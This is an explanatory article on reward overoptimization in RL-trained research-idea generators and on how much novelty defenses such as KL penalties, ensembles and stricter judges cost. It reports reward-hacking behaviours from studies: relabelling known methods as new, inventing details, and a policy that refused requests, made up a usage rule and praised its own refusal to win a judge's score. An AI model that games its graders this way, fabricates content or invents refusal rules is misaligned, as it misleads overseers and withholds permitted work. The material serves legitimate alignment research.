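# Measuring how much defenses against reward overoptimization cost in research novelty

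## What does it mean for a defense against reward hacking to cost novelty?

A research idea generator is a language model that takes a question or topic and writes a short research proposal, naming a problem, a method and a plan for testing the method. Developers can train it by reinforcement learning: the model produces many proposals, a second model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring proposals more likely. The scoring model makes mistakes, and with enough training pressure the generator drifts toward proposals that exploit these mistakes and score well without being good. This is called reward hacking. Developers respond with defenses that constrain the generator or make the scoring harsher. But truly unusual ideas, like proposals that exploit the scorer's mistakes, tend to differ from the scorer's training data, so a defense that removes the exploits may also remove some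 of the unusual ideas. The novelty lost this way is the defense's novelty cost.

### The training loop

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete loop of this kind, using 400 real research requests, each with a review of the relevant literature. The policy (the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over the ideas it may produce) reads one request and its review and samples eight ideas. A reward model, meaning a learned scorer whose output the policy is trained to raise, then scores each idea. In *TIGER*, the reward model had learned to predict the ratings of one researcher, human or machine. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each idea's reward with those of the other seven and makes the better ideas more probable and the worse ones less probable. The loop then moves on to the next request. Because GRPO uses only relative rewards, the policy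 does not change if all eight ideas earn the same reward.

The reward can come from quite different sources. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to predict which of two papers had more citations. The judge then compared the policy's ideas in a round-robin tournament, and each idea's reward was its share of wins. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) took research questions from accepted conference papers, hid the papers' solutions, and gave the policy a reward of 1 for an idea that matched the hidden solution and 0 otherwise.

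Instead of updating the policy, a developer can also use best-of-n sampling, which means sampling n ideas and keeping the one with the highest reward. Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it in *IdeaReward* to pick one of seven ideas for each of 60 topics. The selection still depends on the reward model, so it is still affected by that model's flaws.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and hacking

Developers want good ideas, and they use a researcher's predicted rating, a predicted citation count or a match with a published paper as a stand-in for quality. The proxy reward is the score that training raises. The gold reward is a score from a better or more expensive judge, used as a stand-in for true quality and not optimized in training. In TIGER, the policy trained on ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, raised its average proxy reward from 3.64 to 4.77. To get a measure closer to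 the gold reward, Gu and colleagues had Haiku itself choose between two ideas.

The vocabulary comes largely from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a large reward model as the gold judge and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. As training raised the proxy reward, gold reward rose at first and later fell. Overoptimization means optimizing past that turning point. The term refers to the overall trend in gold reward, whereas reward hacking refers to individual outputs that score well because of the proxy's flaws rather than their own quality. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) treats the two terms as near synonyms, which does little harm for chat models. Distinguishing them helps when measuring novelty, because some outputs can be hacks while average gold reward is still rising.

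In ideation, a policy might hack the reward by presenting a known method as new. Suppose it is asked for a way to make language models reason more reliably. A well-known answer is to sample several solutions and take a majority vote. The policy proposes this, calls it "consensus-calibrated epistemic aggregation", and adds a four-stage experiment plan, six baselines and a paragraph on broader significance. If the reward model has learned that good proposals tend to have long experiment plans and confident statements of contribution, the proposal scores well, though an expert would quickly recognize the majority vote. Gu and colleagues list polished descriptions and repackaged literature among the things a policy may be rewarded for, and automated evaluators do miss repackaging. When Xin and colleagues gave four such evaluators 50 ideas from published papers, they rated between 42% and 100%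 of the ideas as novel.

### The defenses, and how each could lose a good idea

The most common defense is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy has moved from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before reward training. It is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes each output than the reference model did. Training then maximizes reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution has a known form, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) analyze in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*:

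π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for an idea y by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward R(y). Suppose the reference model writes a stock idea a thousand times as often as an unusual one. For the trained policy to write both equally often, the unusual idea's reward must be higher by β × ln 1000, or about 6.9β. That gap is 0.07 when β is 0.01 and 1.4 when β is 0.2. So a strong penalty (a large β) can keep a better but unfamiliar idea rare.

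If the ideas score the same, the thousand-to-one ratio is the same at every value of β, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out, so part of the rarity comes from the reference model rather than the defense. A weak penalty can also suppress unusual ideas. At β = 0.01, the relative odds of an unusual idea that scores 0.05 below the stock one shrink by a factor of about 150; at β = 0.2, the factor is under 1.3. A KL penalty could therefore protect some unusual ideas while suppressing others, and the formula alone is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

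Early stopping means ending training before gold reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had much the same effect on gold reward in their setup. Early stopping would reduce novelty if rare good ideas need more training to become common than ordinary good ones do. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) offers some support for this, since it found that GRPO training rarely reinforced correct solutions that had low probability under the policy. But if training seldom reinforces rare solutions at all, more training might not have helped them either, and stopping early would lose little novelty.

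Ensembles replace one reward model with several. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested a rule that takes the lowest score and another that takes the average score minus λ times the variance, so that disagreement lowers the reward. Unfamiliar outputs also produce disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models they had trained to about equal accuracy on familiar data disagreed on outputs unlike that data. Models from different pretraining runs chose a different best output from 16 candidates more than half the time.

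A hypothetical three-member ensemble might score a conventional idea 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and an unusual idea 1.5, 1.3 and 0.2. The unusual idea has the higher average, 1.0 against 0.6, but the lowest-score rule ranks it below the conventional one, at 0.2 against 0.6. Under the variance rule with λ = 0.5, the value Coste and colleagues found best for best-of-n sampling, the unusual idea still ranks higher, with a score of about 0.84, and it falls behind only when λ exceeds roughly 1.2. How much novelty an ensemble sacrifices may therefore depend heavily on how it combines its scores. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding members averages out independent errors but leaves a shared bias in place, so an ensemble whose members all underrate unusual ideas will continue to underrate them as it grows.

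Added quality penalties subtract points for particular faults. TIGER's reward is the taste score minus penalties for unfaithfulness to the literature, lack of novelty, poor feasibility, low significance, incoherence, wrong format and excess length. A separate judge model rates each of the first five dimensions from 0 to 4, and a rating of s subtracts (4 − s)/4 from the reward. The novelty penalty is meant to increase novelty, but the others may reduce it. A bold proposal rated 2 for feasibility, 2 for coherence and 4 on the other dimensions loses 1.0, while a competent rehash rated 1 for novelty and 4 on the other dimensions loses 0.75. The length penalty could also reduce novelty, since an unfamiliar idea may take more explaining. A proposal of 3,000 characters loses a full point, while one of 2,000 loses nothing.

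Stricter judges make the reward harder to earn. Salimi and colleagues had two "analyst" models debate whether an idea matched the hidden solution and let an "evaluator" model decide. On 177 examples labeled by experts, this panel had a precision of 1.00, so every idea it rewarded was a true match, compared with 0.85 for a single model asked once. Its recall was 0.30, so it rejected seven in ten true matches. If it rejects them at random, training slows but the ideas do not become more ordinary. The panel reduces novelty only if it rejects unusual matches more often than ordinary ones, which precision and recall cannot show. A more basic worry is that the reward requires agreement with one published answer, so a different and better answer earns zero however careful the judges are. Salimi and colleagues concede that their reward may favor proposals resembling well-known work.

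### Novelty and diversity

Novelty is how much an idea differs from prior work. In practice, an idea is scored against a chosen set of earlier papers, called the reference pool. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, stress that novelty has little value on its own, since an idea can differ from everything known by being incoherent. Diversity is how much a model's own ideas differ from one another, so measuring it doesn't require a reference pool.

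Novelty and diversity can move in opposite directions. For example, a model might be asked for ten ways to reduce factual errors in a medical chatbot. Before reward training, it suggests ten different established techniques, such as retrieving documents, fine-tuning on checked answers or voting among samples. These are diverse but have almost no novelty. After training, it suggests ten variations on one untried scheme in which several models bet on one another's claims, so novelty is higher but diversity is much lower. A defense that pulls the model back toward its original behavior then brings back the ten established techniques, and a developer who tracks only diversity records an improvement despite the loss of novelty.

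This is why *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) measures novelty and diversity separately. It rates each idea's novelty against related papers and computes diversity as the average distance between ideas in a set. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas may each count as novel and still come from a handful of templates, which scoring ideas one at a time cannot detect. *IDEAFix* (2026) found a similar pattern in its experiments, where some prompts raised the novelty of individual ideas while the models' answers as a group stayed much alike.

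### Three definitions of novelty cost

Novelty cost is the average novelty of ideas without the defense minus the average novelty with it. A positive number means that the defense loses novelty. The subtraction is easy, but both policies change all through training, so the result depends on which moment of one run is set against which moment of the other. There are three sensible ways to match them:

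- (a) At equal gold reward. Both policies produce ideas of the same true quality, and the cost is the novelty given up at that quality.
- (b) At equal hacking rate. The same share of each policy's outputs are hacks. This suits a developer who will tolerate, say, one hack in ten and wants the most novel ideas available under that limit.
- (c) At equal compute. Both runs consume the same resources, including whatever the defense itself uses, such as the extra reward models in an ensemble. This suits someone with a fixed budget.

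The numbers below are invented. They describe two policies, one without a defense and one with it, over 300 hours of training, as if every column could be measured perfectly.

| Policy | GPU-hours | Gold reward | Hacking rate | Novelty (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100 | 0.40 | 10% | 3.0 |
| No defense | 200 | 0.60 | 20% | 3.4 |
| No defense | 300 | 0.45 | 40% | 3.6 |
| Defense | 100 | 0.30 | 3% | 2.7 |
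| Defense | 200 | 0.45 | 6% | 3.0 |
| Defense | 300 | 0.60 | 10% | 3.2 |

At an equal gold reward of 0.60, the undefended policy has a novelty of 3.4 and the defended one 3.2, so the cost is 0.2. At an equal hacking rate of 10%, the undefended policy has 3.0 and the defended one 3.2, so the cost is −0.2. The defense increased novelty in this comparison because it allowed training to run three times as long before hacking reached that rate. At an equal 300 GPU-hours, the cost is 0.4, the largest of the three. This figure is also the most likely to mislead, because the undefended policy's ideas became stranger and worse between hours 200 and 300, and definition (c) counts the defense's reduction of this unwanted strangeness as a cost.

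Definition (a) can give two answers, because an undefended policy's gold reward rises and then falls and can pass through the same value twice. At a gold reward of 0.45, the defended policy's novelty is 3.0. The undefended policy's novelty at that reward is about 3.1 on the way up (interpolated from the first two rows) and 3.6 on the way down, so the cost is either 0.1 or 0.6. Anyone who reports a cost at equal gold reward therefore has to say which side of the peak they used. The rising side is the fairer choice, since no developer would knowingly ship a policy from the falling side when an earlier version had the same gold reward.

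Gao and colleagues advise against a fourth option, matching the policies at equal KL divergence, when comparing across methods. Reinforcement learning reaches a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a comparable amount of optimization.

A full measurement therefore needs the hacking rate, gold quality, novelty, diversity and the strength of the defense, taken at several points in each run. To measure the hacking rate, someone must inspect outputs and decide which ones got their score because of a flaw in the reward model. Gold quality requires a judge that played no part in training. Novelty requires a reference pool that stays the same for both policies, and diversity requires several ideas per request because it is measured between ideas. The strength of the defense might be β, λ, the number of reward models or the stopping step. A single strength yields only one point, so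 an experiment needs several to trace a frontier, the curve of the best attainable combinations of low hacking and high novelty. A developer can then read off how much novelty is lost with each further reduction in hacking.

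## What do curves of gold reward against KL divergence show, and what do they miss?

Few experiments on overoptimization collect all the data needed to fully measure how much a defense reduces novelty. Most report a single plot of gold reward against KL divergence from the reference model. The plot shows how far training can go before quality falls and whether a defense raises peak quality. But it doesn't measure novelty, and a defense can make a good but unusual idea much rarer while gold reward rises.

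### The original experiment

The plot comes from Gao and colleagues, who wanted to measure overoptimization without paying people for the many judgments that a smooth curve requires. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, built for the instruction-following model InstructGPT, as the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. A policy wrote 100,000 pairs of responses to user prompts, and the gold model labeled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers set aside 10% of these synthetic comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

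Since the proxies were trained only on the gold model's labels, any disagreement between the two scores is an error of the proxy. The comparison cannot reveal errors of the gold model itself, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation. One of their sample prompts, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates both kinds of error. With 10 candidates, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, though few people would agree with that ranking.

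### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. They set gold reward to zero at the starting policy and found that two formulas fit the averaged results well:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α_bon − β_bon · d)
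- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α_RL − β_RL · log d)

The coefficients come from fitting the curves to data. These two βs are unrelated to the β that sets the strength of a KL penalty.

Gold reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α_bon − 2β_bon · d, so the peak is at d = α_bon/(2β_bon), where gold reward equals α_bon²/(4β_bon). Gold reward returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α_RL − β_RL · log d − β_RL, so the peak is at d = exp(α_RL/β_RL − 1). Gold reward then returns to its starting level at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

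The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference model can be computed, to a good approximation, from n alone. If u is the fraction of the reference model's outputs that have a lower reward than a given output, then u is uniformly distributed for a single sample and has density n · u^(n−1) for the best of n samples. This density is also the factor by which selection multiplies an output's probability. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected outputs, which is log n − (n − 1)/n.

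| n | KL divergence (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |

Going from 8 samples to 1,000 takes 125 times as much sampling but only slightly more than doubles the distance d. If α_bon were 1 and β_bon were 0.25, gold reward would peak at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which is reached with about 148 samples.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula for best-of-n's KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound. In its counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so choosing the preferred one from any number of samples gives a divergence of at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.91 at n = 1000. The formula is nearly exact when samples almost never repeat, as is the case for the exact text of long research proposals. But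 stock ideas do repeat in different words, so the divergence measured over ideas may be much smaller than the divergence measured over text.

The best-of-n curve has been tested unusually well. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to n = 1000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the curve still fit. The curve for reinforcement learning is less well supported, and it cannot be right at the origin, where its slope is infinite. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fitted it to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The reinforcement learning curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, did about as well, and that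 is the shape of the best-of-n curve. The rise and fall is therefore much better established than the exact formula.

Using larger proxy reward models or training them on more data raised the peak gold reward, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

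Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mostly to outputs that have moved outside the reward model's training data, where its scores no longer track quality. This matters for novelty because unusual ideas, good and bad, also lie outside that data. If the proxy were simply quality plus random noise, optimization would select partly for noise, and gold reward would rise more slowly than proxy reward (half as fast if noise and quality had equal variance), but it would never fall.

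### Does a KL penalty improve the curve?

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in almost all of their reinforcement learning runs. In one set of runs they varied the penalty's strength, and gold reward plotted against KL divergence followed the same curve in all of them. With a stronger penalty, the policy stopped at a smaller KL divergence, where its gold reward matched that of an unpenalized run at the same divergence, so a developer could have got the same result by stopping an unpenalized run early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised proxy reward but did not measurably raise gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to training settings.

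Later experiments suggest that a KL penalty can do more than early stopping does. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions and stopped every run early. The 3-billion-parameter model won 44% of comparisons against reference answers when trained without a KL penalty and 53% with one. The two figures should have been close if the penalty only had the same effect as early stopping. On grade-school math with a rule-based reward, however, a KL penalty lowered a small model's accuracy from 52% to 44%.

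Ackermann and colleagues also tested a defense that clearly shifted the curve. "Reference resets" periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, so the penalty applies only to recent drift. On a summarization task with a gold reward model, resets beat an ordinary KL penalty at every strength, so weakening that penalty did not reproduce the gain. They attribute the gain to resets steering training toward policies whose reward changes little when the policy changes slightly, and for which the reward model is more accurate.

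A KL penalty is also not guaranteed to prevent overoptimization. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that the outcome depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. If these errors are rare enough (light-tailed), relaxing the penalty keeps improving the policy. If they are more common (heavy-tailed), some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward but are no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that adding a KL penalty did not prevent reward hacking in a setup modeled on the original experiment, with the language model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge.

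The horizontal axis, KL divergence, also has problems. Gao and colleagues warn against matching methods by KL divergence because the methods drift so differently. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In unpenalized reinforcement learning, each step builds on the last, and KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also drift in ways that affect neither reward, or change its behavior a great deal through a small, well-aimed shift. Even a single method may need different KL limits for different models. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a method without a reference penalty ran without immediate collapse on models of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, but a 2.8-billion-parameter model showed severe overoptimization at similar KL divergence.

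### How much optimization can the preference data support?

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons behind the proxy but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that a developer allows, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. More precisely, they prove that

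gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of gold reward among responses and p is the fraction of all possible responses that would be relevant to a given prompt.

The proof treats optimization as picking the best of a set of random draws. If gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of m responses beats the average by about σ · √(2 log m). The data limit this gain because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and contain no information about any others. The KL budget K also limits it, because reliably picking the best of m responses takes about log m nats. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, further optimization has no more information about quality to use and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The budget should therefore grow with log M, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more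 nats.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The first two are too close to distinguish, but √(log M) fit better for the larger proxies. The returns to data are small under either rule. For example, √(log M) grows by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

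The result accounts for part of the older curve. A gain proportional to √K is proportional to d, which matches the early rise in the best-of-n formula. The theorem explains why the rise has a ceiling but does not predict how steeply gold reward falls afterwards. In the experiment, the rule fit even though the rewards were not normally distributed. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, and they have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or with policies that undergo training.

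A KL budget tied to the amount of data limits how strongly an idea generator can favor rare ideas, whether they are good ideas or hacks. Making a policy always write an idea that the reference model writes with probability q requires a KL divergence of log(1/q) nats, which is 4.6 for an idea that appears once in 100 attempts and 11.5 for one that appears once in 100,000. A developer with 600 comparisons who set the budget at log 600, or 6.4 nats, could not make the policy always write an idea that the reference model writes less than once in 600 attempts.

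### Similar curves can hide very different outputs

Gold reward is an average of scores for individual responses, and policies with similar averages can behave quite differently. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* by Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), gold reward leveled off under a KL penalty instead of collapsing, while proxy reward kept climbing. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. Among policies that started from the same Qwen model, the unmatched share was 41% for those trained against a Qwen proxy and 43% for those trained against a Llama proxy, so by this measure the two sets were overoptimized to a similar degree.

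The two groups of policies answered very differently. When asked about studies, laws and novels that do not exist, policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details 97% of the time, compared with 17% for those trained against the Llama proxy. But the policies trained against the Llama proxy left 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up. Neither proxy checked facts. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, and the Llama proxy gave higher scores to answers that seemed diligent. In research proposals, the first scoring pattern might lead to invented prior results and the second to a plan with no idea in it, and a developer would want a different remedy for each.

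Gold reward can also rise because a policy has learned to exploit the gold judge. Liu and colleagues trained policies against judges that reason before they score, and gold reward kept increasing. When they read the outputs, they found that one policy had learned to refuse the request, make up a usage rule that forbade it, and append an assessment praising the refusal. The gold judge rated this highly even after they rewrote its instructions to catch it. The same policy scored about 90% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge.

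These are failures of the judge or of averaging over many prompts. Novelty can be lost even with a perfect gold judge and only one prompt, and we can work out how from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

### What a KL penalty does to a good unusual idea

The formula multiplies each idea's reference probability by exp(R(y)/β). It follows from the training objective, which for a policy π that gives idea y the probability π(y) is

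Σ π(y) · R(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

With Z as the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, the formula reads

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Substituting this into the objective gives β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective.

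As in the earlier thousand-to-one example, two ideas with equal proxy rewards keep their reference ratio at every value of β.

Suppose the reference model can answer a research question with three ideas:

- A conventional idea has probability 0.90, proxy reward 1 and gold reward 1.
- A hack has probability 0.09, proxy reward 3 and gold reward 0.
- A good unusual idea has probability 0.01, proxy reward 3 and gold reward 3.

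The reward model scores the conventional idea and the unusual one correctly, but not the hack. At β = 0.5, the three weights are 0.90 · e² = 6.65, 0.09 · e⁶ = 36.31 and 0.01 · e⁶ = 4.03. Dividing each by their sum, 46.99, gives the bottom row of the table. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Policy | Conventional | Hack | Good unusual | Mean proxy | Mean gold | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
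| Reference model | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 1.20 | 0.93 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 76.8% | 20.9% | 2.3% | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| β = 1 | 54.9% | 40.6% | 4.5% | 1.90 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| β = 0.5 | 14.2% | 77.3% | 8.6% | 2.72 | 0.40 | 1.58 |

Raising β from 0.5 to 2 cuts the hack's share of outputs from about 77% to 21% and more than doubles mean gold reward, from 0.40 to 0.84. A plot of gold reward against KL divergence shows this improvement, but it doesn't show that the good unusual idea's share falls by the same factor, from 8.6% to 2.3%, so there are still nine hacks for each good unusual idea. Gold reward rises because the conventional idea replaces both, and nearly all of the outputs it replaces were worthless.

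If an expert rated the novelty of the conventional idea and the hack at 1 and the unusual idea at 5, average novelty would drop from 1.34 to 1.09. The gold judge in this example correctly values the unusual idea at three times the conventional one, yet average gold reward still rises as the unusual idea disappears. A policy that wrote the conventional idea 84% of the time, the hack 16% of the time and the unusual idea never would also have a mean gold reward of 0.84, at a KL divergence of only 0.03 nats. A developer could not tell from the plot that the best idea was gone.

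Whether the stronger penalty is better depends on how the ideas are used. If a user reads one idea and acts on it, the policy with β = 2 is better. A laboratory that generates 1,000 ideas and has experts check the high-scoring ones does better with β = 0.5, which gives it about 86 good unusual ideas, compared with about 23 at β = 2. Nine in ten high-scoring ideas are hacks at either setting, so the experts check ten ideas for each good one they find, and the stronger penalty doesn't make their work more efficient.

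Repairing the reward model has a very different effect. If the hack's proxy reward fell from 3 to 1, at β = 0.5 the hack's share would be about 6%, the good unusual idea's share about 36%, and mean gold reward 1.65. This defense uses information about which high-scoring idea is bad, and a KL penalty does not. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training against imperfect automatic checkers, makes the same point in general terms, saying that the penalty limits how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change.

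Two simplifications in the example affect what one can conclude from it. First, gold reward is highest before any training, so the curve has no initial rise. In a real run, the reference model also writes plainly bad proposals that the reward model scores low, and removing these raises gold reward at first. Second, the hack and the unusual idea have exactly the same proxy reward. If their rewards differed, a stronger penalty would move the mix back toward the reference model's nine hacks for each good unusual idea, which could worsen or improve it. If the unusual idea scored 3.5, there would be about 3.3 hacks for each good unusual idea at β = 0.5 and 7.0 at β = 2. If the hack scored 3.5 instead, the ratio would fall from about 24.5 to 11.6 over the same increase in β.

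Actual training also falls short of the ideal optimum. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested this on a model small enough to compute every probability exactly. The model learned single-digit multiplication from a checker that accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer for each problem. Since both answers earned the same reward, the formula predicts that the ratio of their probabilities stays constant. The ratio changed because all the problems share the same model parameters, so a reward on one problem changes the answers to others. With a standard form of GRPO, a wrong answer that the checker accepted on only one problem became rarer, while one that it accepted on every problem took over.

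When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training without a penalty was already removing the hacks. A KL penalty of 0.3 stopped this and restored the starting mix of right and wrong answers, as the formula predicts. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty "is not a free defense". If training favored the hacks instead, the same pull toward the starting mix would help.

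The second case may be closer to idea generation. A padded experiment plan or a grand name for a known method could raise the score on almost any research topic, while a good unusual idea usually answers only one question. If the pattern carries over, training without a penalty would favor such hacks over good ideas by more than the formula predicts, and a penalty would protect the good ideas' share relative to the hacks'. This is a large extrapolation, because the pattern comes from a model with about 100,000 parameters and two-digit answers.

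### Distance from the reference model is not distance from the literature

The horizontal axis shows how far a policy has moved from its starting point, but the calculation does not support reading that distance as even a rough measure of novelty, because it includes no comparison with earlier papers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that implementations often estimate the KL penalty token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), subtracting the reference model's log-probability from the policy's.

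A policy can therefore have a large KL divergence from the reference model without producing any new ideas. Suppose it begins every proposal with a sentence that the reference model would use once in 1,000 times, and then continues exactly as the reference model would. Its KL divergence is log 1000, or 6.9 nats, which is more than best-of-1000 sampling can reach, but the ideas in its proposals are the same as before. Or suppose it learns to propose a forgotten method from an old paper that the reference model almost never mentions. The KL divergence is again large, but a check against the literature would find no novelty.

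A policy can also produce novel ideas more often while staying close to the reference model, because the reference model may already write an unpublished idea on rare occasions. In the three-idea example, the policy with β = 2 writes the unusual idea more than twice as often as the reference model does, yet its KL divergence from that model is only 0.07 nats. A developer could therefore be wrong to pick the policy with the largest KL divergence as the most novel, or to assume that a policy near the reference model must be unoriginal.

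## Do defenses make a language model's outputs less varied?

Diversity is easier to measure than novelty, so researchers who train models for chat, summarization or math have measured it fairly often. A few have measured it at different strengths of the KL penalty. Their results seem to conflict, partly because there are two different predictions about what the penalty does.

### Two opposed predictions

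Reward training narrows a model's outputs, so a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model, should preserve more of that model's diversity. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) supports this with a theorem and with experiments on planning problems. Diversity kept falling without a KL penalty, and adding one preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy. The penalty helped when the base model was already capable, but it could hinder learning when the base model was weak. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a guarantee that sounds stronger. It proves that the best policy under a KL penalty gives a nonzero probability to everything the reference model could write, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse.

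The pessimistic prediction is that a stronger penalty reduces novelty by keeping good, unusual ideas near their low starting probability, as in the three-idea example.

Both predictions can be right about the same policy, because a set of stock ideas can be diverse but have almost no novelty. An experimenter can test the optimistic prediction by sampling each prompt many times at several penalty strengths and measuring how much the samples at each strength differ. Testing the pessimistic prediction requires measuring how often the policy writes good outputs that the reference model rarely writes.

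Many studies report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and treat a fall in it as a loss of diversity. But pass@k also rises with accuracy. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* that the number of distinct correct answers does too. For example, a policy that is right 20% of the time and splits its correct answers evenly between two solutions finds an average of 1.14 distinct solutions in eight attempts. A policy that is always right but uses one of them 90% of the time finds 1.57, even though its correct answers are less varied. d'Aliberti and colleagues instead compute the probability that two correct answers use different solutions, which is 0.50 for the first policy and 0.18 for the second.

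### Why training can collapse even with a penalty

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that KL-regularized reinforcement learning often targets a single-peaked distribution, so even a model that solves the training problem perfectly loses its diversity. They count a distribution as diverse only if every high-reward output has a high probability. This explains how they can disagree with *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, since an output can have a nonzero probability that is still far too small for it ever to appear.

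Weak regularization can concentrate a model's outputs on a single answer. If the reference model is equally likely to write two outputs and one scores 0.1 higher, then at a penalty strength of β = 0.001 the ideal policy writes the better one about 10⁴³ times as often. Equal rewards can also leave one answer dominant, because the ideal policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for outputs with the same reward. If a checker gives every correct answer a reward of 1, the correct answer that was most likely under the reference model remains the most likely correct answer at any penalty strength.

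When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, there is exactly one value of β at which two outputs become equally likely:

β = (difference in reward) / (difference in log reference probability)

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, a familiar output has a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one has a reward of 1. Their log reference probabilities are −4.05 and −5.95, so the balance point is β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. By the same formula, the rarer output would appear about 22 times as often as the familiar one at β = 0.05, but only a quarter as often at β = 0.5. Diversity between the two outputs peaks near β = 0.13, while the rarer, better output becomes steadily less common as β rises. An experiment that compares just two penalty strengths could therefore find that the stronger one raises diversity or lowers it, depending on where the two lie relative to the peak.

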